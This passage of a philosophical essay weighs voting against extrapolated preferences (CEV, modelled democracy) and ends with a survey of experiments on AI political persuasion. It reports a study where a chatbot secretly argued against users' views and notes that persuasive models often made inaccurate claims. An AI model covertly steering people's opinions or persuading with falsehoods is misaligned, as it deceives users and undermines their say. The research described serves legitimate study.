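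Harsanyi also sets aside what he calls spurious preferences. For example, a man may wash his hands dozens of times a day because of a compulsion he would rather not have. Other people talk themselves into liking whatever is fashionable, and may no longer know what they really like.

If fairness means giving equal weight to interests, it favors whichever method tracks those interests more accurately. Suppose patients choosing for themselves pick the better of two medicines 70% of the time. A machine that predicts their informed preferences would serve them better if it were right 90% of the time, but worse if it were right only 60% of the time. Harsanyi's theory gives no reason to favor extrapolation other than greater accuracy. That accuracy is hard to measure because, as he concedes, informed preferences are theoretical constructs that nobody can observe directly. A doctor can at least check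 whether Ron's pneumonia clears up. If the machine predicted that the villagers would want on reflection to dig through the graves, they would have no comparable way to check its prediction.

Harsanyi counts all true preferences except antisocial ones, such as those that come from sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He thought that concern for other people's preferences rests on goodwill toward them, and that goodwill toward one person can't require helping them hurt another. In Arbital's lottery example, he would give no weight to the wish for a hell, but he would count the health and comfort of the people who wish for it as much as anyone's. This exclusion goes beyond idealization, which might not remove antisocial preferences, since a sadist who learned more and thought harder could still be a sadist.

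Sen and Williams object in their introduction that utilitarianism, the family of theories that includes Harsanyi's, treats people merely as places where utility is found. People matter as individuals no more than particular petrol tanks matter in a study of national fuel consumption. To judge an action, a utilitarian needs to know how it changes the total, but not who did what to whom, except where that affects the total. This is why the formula can't reflect the difference between matching and influence. As long as Ana is equally well off, *W* is the same whether she campaigned to close the street or a machine guessed that she would like it closed.

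### Preferences about other people

Ronald Dworkin, in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), objected to counting any preference about how others should fare, whether malicious or generous. He called these external preferences. BLTC Research's *Preference* summarizes them as preferences about what other people do or get, as opposed to personal preferences, which are about what I do or get.

Dworkin imagines a town that has to choose between a swimming pool and a theater. Suppose 40 residents want the pool because they swim, 45 want the theater because they like plays, and 15 would use neither but want the swimmers to have their pool because they admire athletes. The pool wins by 55 to 45. If the town counted only personal preferences, the theater would win by 45 to 40. The theatergoers lose because the swimmers are popular. Dworkin calls this double counting, since each swimmer benefits from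 their own preference and again from their admirers'. The theatergoers would have the same complaint if the 15 voted for the pool because they despised actors.

In *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng argues against Harsanyi that adding up people's preferences can count some people's welfare more than once, even when the preferences are informed. A mother's informed preferences will include a wish for her daughter to do well. If we add up everyone's informed preferences, we count the daughter's welfare once for her and again for her mother, while an orphan's welfare counts only once. Ng concludes that Harsanyi should have gone one step further and counted happiness instead of informed preferences.

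This objection is a bigger problem for CEV than for a vote about a swimming pool, because CEV depends on what everybody would want an AI to do with the world, and most of any answer will be about other people. An AI that ignored external preferences would also leave animals and the dead unprotected, since Arbital's version of CEV relies on the wishes of living people to protect them.

Ignoring preferences about how other people should fare causes problems in ordinary politics too. Two of the villagers wanted to spare the graves for the sake of the dead. If that doesn't count, the decision leaves out their strongest reason. A free man who votes to abolish slavery is also expressing such a preference.

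Dworkin thought that voting couldn't separate external preferences from personal ones, so he didn't propose removing them from the count. The two are often mixed in one mind, as when someone wants to live on a street because of who is kept off it. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, puts personal preferences based on external ones in their own category when discussing how to "launder" preferences. Dworkin's remedy was to give individuals rights that put certain decisions beyond the reach of a majority, so that slavery, for example, could not be put to a vote. A machine that understood why people wanted things might be able to separate the two kinds of preference, and it could do so for present preferences as easily as for extrapolated ones.

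Sen and Williams give an example in which the strength of a preference is also a poor guide to how much it should count. Mr. A doesn't want to read a certain book, and he wants even more strongly that Ms. B not read it. We shouldn't conclude that the stronger wish matters more, because he has a right to decide what he reads but not what she reads. Better information about the book wouldn't give him a right to decide for her.

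### Debts and other claims

In his 1990 paper "Fairness", John Broome argues that fairness requires us to satisfy people's claims in proportion to their strength. Wintein and Heilmann (2024), in *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, illustrate this with a case in which Romeo owes Abram 20 and Benvolio 60 but has only 40 left. Both men have equally strong claims to repayment, so each should get back half of what he is owed, which is 10 for Abram and 30 for Benvolio.

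Abram might well want all 40, but his claim is only to the 20 that Romeo borrowed. If Romeo gave him 30, the last 10 would be a gift, which could satisfy Abram's preferences but would not satisfy his claim any further.

For Broome, a claim is a reason to give someone a good because we owe it to them. Piller explains in *Treating Broome Fairly* that claims can come from needs, rights, gratitude or other sources, and that Broome leaves the list open. Wanting something isn't enough to give you a claim to it, and even needing it may not be. If you need an onion for your dinner, you might have a claim on a neighbor you have often helped, but hardly on anyone else.

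Broome's notion of fairness is purely comparative. Paying Abram 5 and Benvolio 15, or paying them both nothing, would be just as fair as paying them 10 and 30. Broome thinks that Romeo should pay what he can, but for reasons other than fairness. Wintein and Heilmann instead treat satisfying such claims as fully as possible as part of fairness.

The theory's main strength is that it explains why a lottery can be fairer than a choice. Suppose two patients have equal claims to a drug, but there is only one dose. If it would do each of them the same good, Harsanyi's average is the same whether the doctor tosses a coin or picks a favorite. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin is fairer. Broome's explanation is that the coin gives equal claims an equal chance. The coin is still only second best, because perfect fairness would mean giving the dose to neither patient. But as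 Piller says, the doctor should treat one of them anyway, because the benefit outweighs the unfairness.

In the village case where the near well stands in the burial ground, a majority vote gives the three villagers who want the near well everything and the other two nothing. A coin toss gives all five a 50% chance of getting their way. Drawing one name from a hat and letting that villager choose gives each a 20% chance of deciding, but those who want the near well have a 60% chance of getting their way and the others have a 40% chance. If each villager has an equal claim to the well they prefer, Broome's theory favors the coin toss over a majority vote, whether the villagers' preferences are present or extrapolated.

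Piller notes that applying Broome's theory takes a further ethical judgment about what people have claims to. If sick people have a claim to a reasonably long life, the young have a stronger claim to scarce treatment than the old. If everyone just has a claim to medical attention, the young have no stronger claim. The choice between voting and CEV depends on a similar judgment, since villagers may not have a claim to the well they prefer. If they have a claim to clean water, an official should test the wells, and their preferences are at most evidence about what they need. If they have a claim to a say, the village should hold a vote. CEV would follow most directly if people had a claim to whatever they would want on reflection, and its defenders would have to argue that they do.

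Some claims change only when the person who holds them acts. If a machine correctly predicts that Abram would forgive Romeo's debt of 20 after thinking about it for a month, Romeo still owes it until Abram actually forgives him. Promises, property and consent all work this way, because they let people change what others owe them by doing something. By contrast, a villager who refuses clean water because she thinks the well is cursed needs it no less. Extrapolated preferences may therefore be a good guide to claims based on need, but a poor guide to claims that people can give up or transfer.

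The strengths of claims are also hard to measure outside simple cases like debt, as Kirkpatrick and Eastwood (2014) argue in *Broome's Theory of Fairness and the Problem of Quantifying the Strengths of Claims*. This matters to anyone building the theory into software. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that applies Broome's theory to AI, recommends respecting claims in proportion to their strength, and adding randomness to automated decisions as a way to do this.

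Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, also treat AI alignment as a matter of fairness to people with competing claims. They criticize the ideas that an AI should simply follow human intentions and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless, because both leave too much open when a system affects many parties, and neither gives enough weight to the need to justify the system's actions to the people it affects. Suppose a landlord asks an assistant to write a letter that will frighten a tenant into leaving. The assistant can know exactly what the landlord wants, now or on reflection, and still not know whether it may treat the tenant that way. Asking the tenant would reveal a second preference that conflicts with the first. The assistant needs a principle for deciding whether the landlord or the tenant has a justified complaint.

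Gabriel and Keeling want such principles to come from fair processes. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) likewise says that the principles should come from fair social deliberation and that people should actively endorse them. Only real people can give that endorsement, which seems to favor asking them. But one of the processes Gabriel considered in 2020 is a choice behind a veil of ignorance, where people pick principles without knowing what position in society they will have. Like CEV, this choice is hypothetical, but it takes knowledge away from people instead of adding it, so that they can't favor themselves. An account based on fair process can therefore count hypothetical preferences, as long as someone justifies the resulting principles to the people who will live under them.

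### Does the public have to decide?

Gabriel and Keeling worry that aligning AI with one moral outlook could impose values on people who reject them. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) ask whether such worries show that the public should decide. (Kevin Baum is not the Seth Baum who distinguished standing, measurement and aggregation.) They compare democratic approaches, where the people affected choose an AI's rules, with "epistocratic" ones, where designers defer to moral theories or experts. We can't justify the rules by showing that they are correct, because reasonable people disagree about values and even about whether there are correct ones. Defenders of democracy hope to justify the rules by giving everyone a say.

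Steingrüber and Baum's argument is about who chooses an AI's values, not how to train a model. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, argued that collecting moral judgments from crowds, training on human feedback and training on written principles all fail to give people good reason to accept an AI's controversial moral decisions. Steingrüber and Baum reply that these are ways of putting values into a system, and that either experts or the public could choose those values.

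Some people defend democracy instrumentally, arguing that it gets better results. One version of this argument is that people know better than experts what is good for them. Steingrüber and Baum reply that defenders of democracy must deal with cases where people seem to vote against their own interests and show that experts would do worse.

Another version relies on Condorcet's jury theorem. If each of 101 voters independently has a 60% chance of picking the better of two options, the majority will pick it about 98% of the time. But if each has only a 40% chance, the majority will pick it about 2% of the time. Real voters also aren't independent, since they read the same news and copy each other. In the arsenic case, all five villagers had made the same mistake, and adding a thousand more who had made it wouldn't have helped. Weaker versions of the theorem avoid some of these problems, but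 Steingrüber and Baum add that the theorem could also be used to defend a panel of experts. The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer, which is hard to reconcile with the uncertainty that made democracy attractive.

According to non-instrumental defenses, rule by experts is wrong even when it works well, because it lets some people coerce others. Steingrüber and Baum think that whether you are coerced depends on your alternatives. Suppose your shopping assistant refuses to buy meat because its designers disapprove. If you can easily use another assistant or go to the butcher yourself, the designers have coerced you no more than a vegan supermarket coerces its customers. If everyone has to shop through that one assistant, they may have coerced you. Experts could therefore avoid coercion without holding a vote, by making sure people can always choose between differently aligned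 systems.

This way out isn't available to CEV, at least as Yudkowsky first imagined it, because his AI would act for humanity as a whole, and people who disliked the result couldn't switch to another AI. CEV also doesn't fit neatly under either democracy or expertise. It gives moral experts no special authority, but the people it counts don't take part, so it can't be justified on the grounds that everyone had a say.

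A vote may not be the only way to justify coercion. Steingrüber and Baum mention a rule for acting under moral uncertainty: choose the option with the highest expected value across the moral views that might be right. Suppose the designers of the shopping assistant are 70% confident that buying meat is harmless and 30% confident that it is seriously wrong. If blocking a purchase is a loss of 1 on the first view and a gain of 10 on the second, its expected value is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 1 = 2.3, so under this rule they should block it. The designers can calculate this without asking any customers. A democrat would have to explain why the calculation is the wrong kind of justification to give a customer who wanted to buy meat.

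Democratic procedures need a justification too. Somebody has to decide who votes and how, and any recognizably democratic answer assumes that people should take part freely and equally. Some of those affected may reject that assumption. Everyone may also agree only on a few bland rules. Designers would then have to fill in the rest, which would raise the worry about coercion again.

Steingrüber and Baum conclude that neither approach may be enough alone, and suggest combining them in ways that vary with the situation. For example, the public could identify the considerations that matter, and experts could add any that people have missed. In the village, that would mean having somebody test the water before the vote.

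### One person, one weight

Giving everyone equal weight can't settle these theories' disagreement about idealization. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, when there are two options, majority rule is the only method that meets four conditions. The method must give a result for every possible set of preferences (a tie is allowed), treat all voters alike, treat both options alike, and break a tie in favor of an option when one more person comes over to it. The proof starts from a list of which option each person favors, and it holds whether that list comes from ballots or from a machine's predictions.

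In the arsenic case, swapping any two villagers' names would not change the count of their votes or of their extrapolated preferences. Harsanyi's formula likewise gives each person a weight of 1/*n* whether *U* measures present or informed preferences. Both methods count everyone equally, so equal counting is no reason to prefer either one.

Defenders of CEV and defenders of voting have to argue about what each person is entitled to. It might be a say in the decision, which people don't get from even a perfect prediction of what they would want. Or it might be equal concern for their interests, which a vote can fail to provide when voters are uninformed.

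## Is it unfair to count preferences formed in ignorance?

Ignorance makes people's votes a poor guide to their interests only if they would vote differently once they knew more. Political scientists can't rerun an election with better-informed voters, so they estimate the difference from surveys. An information effect is the gap between the opinions people report and the opinions a statistical model predicts the same people would hold if they were well informed.

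In theory, being well informed is a very demanding standard. Althaus's *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003), a book about information effects in American opinion, cites the political scientist Jane Mansbridge, who identified people's interests with what they would prefer if they had perfect information, including what they would learn by living with the results of each choice. No survey can measure that, so researchers usually use a perfect score on a short politics quiz as a substitute.

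### How the estimate works

Suppose a town of 1,000 people is deciding whether to build a tram line. Interviewers ask everyone whether they support it and whether they have a university degree, then give them a short true-or-false quiz about politics. For simplicity, each person either passes or fails the quiz.

| Group | Residents | Passed the quiz | Support among those who passed | Support among those who failed | Support now | Predicted support if all passed |
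|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 400 | 300 | 50% | 40% | 47.5% | 50% |
| No degree | 600 | 150 | 60% | 40% | 45% | 60% |
| Whole town | 1,000 | 450 | 53% | 40% | 46% | 56% |

Only 46% of residents support the tram, so it would lose a vote. To estimate what an informed town would want, an analyst fits a logistic regression, which is an equation for how likely each person is to support the tram, given their quiz result and background:

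ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bK* + *cG* + *dKG*

*p* is the probability that a person supports the tram. *K* is 1 if they passed the quiz and 0 if they failed, and *G* is 1 if they have a degree and 0 if they don't. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps every prediction between 0% and 100%. The last term lets the effect of knowledge differ between people with and without degrees. Weith, following earlier political scientists, includes such a term for every background variable. In this town, the best fit is roughly *a* = −0.41, *b* = 0.81, *c* = 0 and *d* = −0.41.

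The analyst then sets *K* to 1 for everyone and changes nothing else. Each graduate now has a 50% chance of supporting the tram, and everyone else has a 60% chance. The average for the town is 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 60% = 56%. The information effect is therefore 10 points, and the tram would win.

Of the 450 people who passed, 53% support the tram, but two-thirds of them have degrees, compared with 40% of the town. The regression corrects for this by keeping the town's actual mix of backgrounds. Real studies follow the same steps with finer quiz scores and many more background variables, such as income, age, race, religion and region.

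The village well shows one limit of the method. The estimate comes from comparing people who know more with people who know less. None of the villagers knew about the arsenic, so a survey of the village could not have shown what difference that knowledge would make.

### What the surveys show

Althaus found that collective opinion differed from predicted informed opinion by an average of 6.5 percentage points. Individual opinions shifted by an average of 12.8 points, but in different directions, so some of the shifts canceled out. Correcting for information effects changed the collective preference on nearly half of the questions about governance. Predicted informed opinion was less conservative about the environment and equal rights, but more conservative about morality and the proper limits of government.

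The philosopher Ahlstrom-Vij (2022), in *The Case for Modelled Democracy*, applied the method to the United Kingdom's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, in which Remain got 48.1% of the vote. He used a 2017 survey of 2,194 people, of whom 1,467 had voted and answered all the relevant questions. Support for Remain in this group was 49.4% and rose to 54.5% when he set everyone's knowledge to the maximum.

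A newer analysis of the same survey, Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen's *As We Like It* (2023), found an effect about twice as large. They filled in missing answers statistically and weighted the data so that informed and uninformed people were more alike in age, gender, income and education. They put informed support for Remain at 57.8% if they held party loyalty constant and 58.7% if they didn't. Using a separate survey of 30,842 people from 2019, Ahlstrom-Vij's *Political Knowledge* (2024) found an effect of only 4.3 points. All of these estimates favor Remain, but they differ in size, and Ahlstrom-Vij worked on all of them. In *Modeling information effects in R with the informationeffects package*, a guide to the method, he notes that there is no established way to calculate a margin of error for such estimates.

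Effects on ordinary elections tend to be smaller. Ahlstrom-Vij reports that the political scientist Larry Bartels studied six American presidential elections and found that incumbents did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democrats almost two points better. None of the winners would have changed. Similar studies found that the outcome would probably have changed in one of six Canadian elections and two of six Swedish ones.

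Information effects also seem to have shrunk in the United States. In *Do We Live in a “Post-Truth” Era?*, Ahlstrom-Vij found that they declined between 2004 and 2016 for party preference, immigration, same-sex adoption and gun laws. He reads the decline as evidence that facts had come to matter less to what people want, in which case adding knowledge would now change fewer results. The decline doesn't mean that voters had become better informed.

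Some researchers doubt that political knowledge makes much difference. They argue that voters can use shortcuts, such as following a party they trust, and end up voting much as they would if they knew more. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that if this were so, there would be no information effects to find. In *Knowledge and collective preferences*, Sturgis (2003) estimated informed opinion for the same respondents using both regression and a deliberative poll, which surveys people before and after balanced briefing and discussion. Both methods showed that knowledge had a strong effect. But *What People Know isn't as Important as We Thought* (2011) reports on an article by Matthew Levendusky that challenges the conventional view that knowledge has a strong effect, and *Impact of Political Knowledge on the Voting Decision* (2023) notes that earlier results varied.

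### Why equal votes might be unfair

Unlike the five friends' mistake about the poisoned juice, political ignorance is unevenly spread. Althaus found larger information effects among high-school dropouts, poor people and people in rural areas than among college graduates, affluent people and those in cities or suburbs. In the tram example, knowledge likewise moves support by 2.5 points among graduates and by 15 points among everyone else.

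This could make an equal count unfair. Suppose a town prints its ballots only in English. Of its 900 voters, 600 read English, and they favor option A by 330 to 270. The other 300 read only Spanish, and all of them would prefer option B if they could read the ballot. Instead they guess, and their votes split evenly, so option A wins by 480 to 420. If everyone had been able to read the ballot, option B would have won by 570 to 330. Each person had one vote, but only the English readers' preferences affected the result.

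Political ignorance can work similarly. Less informed people are less likely to vote, and more likely to tell surveys they have no opinion or to answer more or less at random. Counting everyone's present preferences equally therefore gives more weight in practice to people who can tell which options serve their interests, and those people tend to be better off already. Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen conclude that taking account of informed preferences is more egalitarian than following stated ones.

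This is the best argument for idealization that depends specifically on fairness. It appeals most directly to equal consideration, but it also has some force for people who care about equal say. Although the Spanish speakers influenced the result, they couldn't use their influence to support what they wanted.

However, the argument supports only a small part of CEV. It gives a reason to correct for missing knowledge, but no reason to change people's motives or imagine they had grown up together. It also assumes that informed preferences are a better guide to people's interests than their votes.

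Ahlstrom-Vij defends a stronger claim, that informed preferences are people's real preferences. Suppose someone votes to cut immigration only because she wrongly thinks this will help the economy. When she learns of her mistake, she will regret her own vote more than a stranger's vote for the same policy. Ahlstrom-Vij thinks this is because she acted against what she really wanted. But she may just feel responsible for what she did, as a driver who hurts someone by accident feels worse than a bystander does. Her regret doesn't show that she had a hidden preference. The fairness argument doesn't need her informed preference to be her real one, though, as long as it is better evidence of what is good for her.

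### Letting predictions decide elections

Ahlstrom-Vij proposes to do this through what he calls modelled democracy. Each voter would give an interview about their political preferences and background and answer questions about politics, instead of marking a ballot. A statistical model would then estimate how everyone would have voted if fully informed, and the predicted result would decide the election. Officials could average the results of several reasonable models. He would avoid using the method with fewer than about 1,000 voters because the estimates would be too unreliable.

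Ahlstrom-Vij presents this as an alternative to epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. John Stuart Mill wanted to give educated people extra votes, and the philosopher Jason Brennan has proposed limiting the vote to people who can show they are competent. Ahlstrom-Vij would let everyone take part.

Estlund's acceptability test rules out any political arrangement that is open to a reasonable objection, even if the objection is wrong. He used it against Mill, arguing that even if education makes people wiser, educated people may also share biases that come from being rich or white, and these could outweigh the benefits of their education. Landa and Pevnick (2019) list this demographic objection alongside another common one, that people can reasonably disagree about who counts as wiser. In *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* (2018), Brennan distinguishes two versions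 of the demographic objection. One is that unequal representation is unfair in itself, and the other is that it leads to decisions that harm people who are already disadvantaged.

Ahlstrom-Vij argues that modelled democracy passes Estlund's test because it holds wealth, race and similar characteristics constant. This is a good answer to the worry that rich people would be overrepresented. In the tram example, people without degrees make up a third of those who passed the quiz, but they still count for 60% of the predicted result.

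Modelled democracy interviews everyone, but within each group it gives people very unequal influence. The prediction for people without degrees comes entirely from the 150 who passed the quiz, so each of them in effect represents four people. If all 550 residents who failed changed their minds, the predicted result would still be 56%. A simpler equation, without the *d* term, would give their answers some indirect influence, but they would have no way to tell how to use it.

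Ahlstrom-Vij replies that voting is valuable because it helps governments do what people want, and that modelled democracy would do this better. He also points to research showing that people are more willing to obey laws when they feel lawmakers have listened to them, and he expects long interviews to give them that feeling. But a protester who explains her views at length, and then learns that the model predicted a different answer for people like her, could reasonably feel that nobody listened.

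### Do informed people differ in other ways?

People who take statins, drugs that lower the risk of heart disease, may have more heart disease than people who don't, because people usually take statins when their risk is already high. Ingham and Wiens use this example in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy* to show that a difference between two groups may not reflect the effect of a treatment. Even if knowledge helps people vote well, they argue, informed voters may have other traits that make them vote badly.

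Ingham and Wiens apply the point to predicted votes. If two people have the same income, education and race, something must explain why one knows more about politics than the other. The better-informed person may be more ambitious, or enjoy collecting facts that support her prejudices, and either trait could affect her vote apart from what she knows. They ask whether informed people choose correctly, but the same problem affects predictions of what people themselves would want.

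Suppose that the residents without degrees who passed the quiz all grew up in politically active families, and that 60% of people from such families support the tram, whether or not they know much about politics. The other residents without degrees grew up in other families, where support is 40%. Teaching them the quiz answers would not change their level of support. The analyst would predict 60% support among people without degrees, but the true figure would still be 45%.

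Party loyalty may be another such trait. The philosopher Michael Hannon argues that strong partisans are more likely both to learn about politics and to reason in a biased way. Ahlstrom-Vij answers that some stubbornness is useful where misinformation is common. In the referendum study, at least, holding party loyalty constant lowered predicted support for Remain by less than one point. Cognitive ability is harder to rule out. People with stronger cognitive skills as teenagers know more about politics later in life, whether or not they go to college. An analyst who simulates higher quiz scores for everyone may therefore be assigning them the opinions of people with stronger cognitive skills.

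Ahlstrom-Vij argues that if critics can name a factor missing from the model, researchers can add it. Critics who can't name one are, on this view, demanding a certainty that no electoral system can provide, because low turnout, unfair districts or technical faults may distort an ordinary election too.

This works against someone who merely says there might be an unknown bias. But Ingham and Wiens name several plausible factors that surveys often don't measure. People can also check an ordinary election by recounting the ballots, but they can't recount the votes they would have cast if they had known more. A voter whose side won the actual count but lost the predicted one could reasonably object that the evidence isn't good enough to overturn her victory. If so, modelled democracy fails Estlund's test, at least with today's methods.

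Ingham and Wiens accept that their argument gives no reason to favor universal suffrage either, since uninformed voters may have biases of their own. But defenders of equal votes can appeal to the value of having a say without claiming that voters choose well, whereas there is little reason to favor modelled democracy unless its predictions are accurate.

### Whose knowledge does the quiz measure?

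The six true-or-false statements in Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen's quiz included claims that polling stations close at 10 p.m. and that there are about 100 members of Parliament. None was about the European Union. The political scientist Arthur Lupia objects that questions like these reflect what academics, journalists and political insiders think is important, and may be a poor test of whether someone can vote competently.

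Ahlstrom-Vij compares the quiz to a medical test. Knowing the size of Parliament can be a sign that someone follows politics, just as a symptom can help a doctor identify a disease without being the disease. He adds that people who know a lot about one area of politics usually know a lot about others, and that short quizzes give similar results to long ones.

That may be enough for measuring who follows politics, but the fairness argument also depends on the quiz covering what people need to know to serve their interests. Poor people might do better than rich people on a quiz about how to appeal a decision about disability benefits, or what it costs to heat a badly insulated apartment. In the guide, Ahlstrom-Vij treats the higher scores of men and of older, richer and more educated people as evidence that the standard quiz works. But a quiz that favored what those groups know would produce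 the same pattern.

He considers the objection that quizzes leave out lived knowledge, such as what it is like to go hungry or to face racism. Because the model holds income and race constant, he says, it preserves what people have learned from their own lives. But it doesn't give that knowledge to anyone else, so a poor voter becomes an expert on Parliament while a rich voter learns nothing about hunger. If ignorance makes it unfair to count present preferences, that should apply to both voters. A more ambitious extrapolation could correct both kinds of ignorance, but it would need to predict how a comfortable person would respond to learning what poverty is like, and a civics quiz provides no data on that.

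### What stays the same when people learn?

Researchers have to choose some characteristics to hold constant in their model, but not all, and their choice affects the answer. If they held nothing constant, the model would give every person the opinions of the average informed citizen. If they held everything constant, including each person's political attitudes, they could never find an information effect.

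When Ahlstrom-Vij left party loyalty and union membership out of his 2022 model, the effect on support for Remain rose from 5.1 to 6.3 points. When he kept them and added a measure of authoritarian attitudes, it fell to 2.5. He thinks there is good reason to leave authoritarian attitudes out, because learning about politics early in life may affect whether a person develops them. But someone who regards those attitudes as part of who she is could object that a model without them describes somebody else's preferences.

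He suggests averaging several models to settle such disagreements. If Remain got 45.5% of the vote in a referendum and these three models gave the same effects as before, their average would be about 4.6 points and Remain would win with 50.1%. If officials added a fourth model that also gave an effect of 2.5 points, the average would fall to 4.1 and Remain would lose with 49.6%. A reader commenting on Cardiff University's *How to vote well* (2019), an article that makes Ahlstrom-Vij's case for a general audience, calls this danger "conceptual gerrymandering", where someone could try thousands of models and pick one that gives the result they want.

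Better data would not remove the problem, because even a machine that could predict exactly how each person would change would need instructions about which changes to allow. The designers of CEV would have to make the same choice, with many more conditions to specify.

### Informing people instead

The most direct remedy for unequal political knowledge is to inform people and let them vote. Similarly, a town that prints its ballots only in English should print them in Spanish too, and doesn't need to predict how its Spanish speakers would have voted.

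Informing people about politics is much harder than translating a ballot. One vote rarely decides an election, so voters have little reason to spend weeks studying. Althaus adds that being informed takes habits of thought that people can't pick up in a few days. Simply sending out information may not help much. In an experiment reported in *Information behavior and political preferences*, Vössing and Weber (2019) found that people use good information they looked for themselves but dismiss what they receive passively. Voter guides can help people choose candidates who share their views, but their readers tend to be people who already follow politics.

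These difficulties also make the predictions harder to defend. Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen point out that people may refuse to believe a fact even though believing it would change their vote. A model can then predict an informed preference that these voters would not adopt even if told the fact. They would lose the election because of an opinion they don't hold and might never hold.

Predictions can still be useful without replacing votes. *How to vote well* links to an online tool that estimates how an informed person with the reader's background would probably vote, and the reader can ignore its advice. Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen suggest that a large information effect should make politicians hesitate before calling a result the will of the people. A government could also use the estimates to find out which groups lack information that matters to them, work with those groups to provide it, and hold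 another vote.

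## Should preferences shaped by manipulation or hardship count as they stand?

Suppose 100 people are about to vote on a new bridge, with 55 in favor and 45 against. The owner of the local ferry then falsely tells them that the bridge will double property taxes. Ten supporters believe him and switch sides, so the bridge loses by 55 to 45.

Everyone cast one ballot, but the ferry owner turned a ten-vote defeat into a ten-vote victory by misleading ten voters. Slipping 20 extra ballots against the bridge into the box would have given him the same margin, 65 to 55. If stuffing the box is unfair, it seems unfair to count these ten votes as they stand. The voters' mistake also differs from ordinary ignorance, which may help nobody in particular, because it helps the person who planted it.

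A campaigner who changed ten minds with good arguments would have shifted the margin just as much, and nobody would call that cheating. People who change their minds for good reasons still vote for what they want, whereas the ten who believed the lie voted against a bridge they would have supported had they known the truth. The ferry owner gained influence by taking it from them, so the complaint is about equal say as well as equal consideration.

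### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Now suppose the ferry owner truthfully tells the 20 voters who live along a bus route that the bridge will close it. Ten of them switch sides, and the bridge again loses by 55 to 45. But a better route will replace the old one within a month, and all ten would switch back if they knew. The bridge's supporters don't have the money to tell them.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as influence that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy. It contrasts this with rational persuasion, which succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny. The ferry owner was not being transparent if he knew about the new route and kept quiet, but if he didn't know, he was campaigning honestly with a bigger budget. The ten voters end up with the same preference for the same reason in both cases,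 so nobody could tell from the voters alone whether he had manipulated them.

Even people who can read a whole conversation find it hard to tell when a true statement is misleading. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people and language models tried to persuade others to choose an answer, and judges labeled the tactics they used. The judges agreed least about which statements were true but misleading, scoring only 0.36 on a common measure where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The disagreement mattered little in that experiment, because persuaders misled people without also lying in only 51 of 3,563 conversations. It could matter more when judging a campaign that fears a lawsuit, because such a campaign has more reason to avoid outright lies.

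A rule that discounted only preferences resting on deliberate falsehoods would be fairly clear, but it would not cover the bus message. A broader rule would discount any preference that people would drop after hearing the other side. It would cover the bus message, but also cases where nobody had manipulated anyone, so manipulation would no longer be a separate reason for idealizing.

### How far can AI move opinions?

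The ferry owner had to change ten votes in a hundred. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on two large experiments with conversational AI, cites an estimate that political advertising usually changes fewer than one in a hundred.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, reports one of these experiments. Nearly 77,000 British adults each discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, which argued for an assigned position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Models that simply tried to be persuasive raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a control group, and models told to use plenty of facts raised it by 10.6. About two-fifths of the effect of talking with one model, GPT-4o, remained a month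 later.

Many of the claims were wrong. Telling a newer version of GPT-4o to use facts cut its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would shift people's views by 15.9 points, and that nearly 30% of the claims it produced would be inaccurate. But instructing a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on both experiments, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*) that a bot that needs enough facts will "run out of good ones".

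In the other experiment, published in *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them. Science News reports that about six minutes with a pro-Trump bot moved Kamala Harris's supporters almost 4 points toward Trump on a 100-point scale. A pro-Harris bot moved Trump's supporters 2.3 points toward her. Few people changed how they planned to vote. Similar conversations in Canada and Poland moved opponents by about 10 points. Roughly a third of the American effect lasted a month, Vargiu and Nai write, and bots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. So even if every campaign used the same chatbot, voters might not get equally accurate information.

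AI now persuades better than skilled people, at least in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters moved people's opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them 4.6 points further. The advantage disappeared when the AI had to write at human speed and length. After five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people who were given more inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied. Voters may therefore be unable to protect their own say by spotting lies.

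AI can also change a result without changing what anyone wants. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which a conversation with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. Most of the effect came from people who already supported the cause. A procedure that counted everyone's present preferences, including those of people who would otherwise not take part, would remove the advantage gained by mobilizing supporters, without having to ask what anyone would want on reflection.

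Researchers paid the participants in all these experiments to have a political conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use by giving 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot. For one group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, support for a monthly payment of $1,500 had moved about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, too little to distinguish from zero. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it 21 points.

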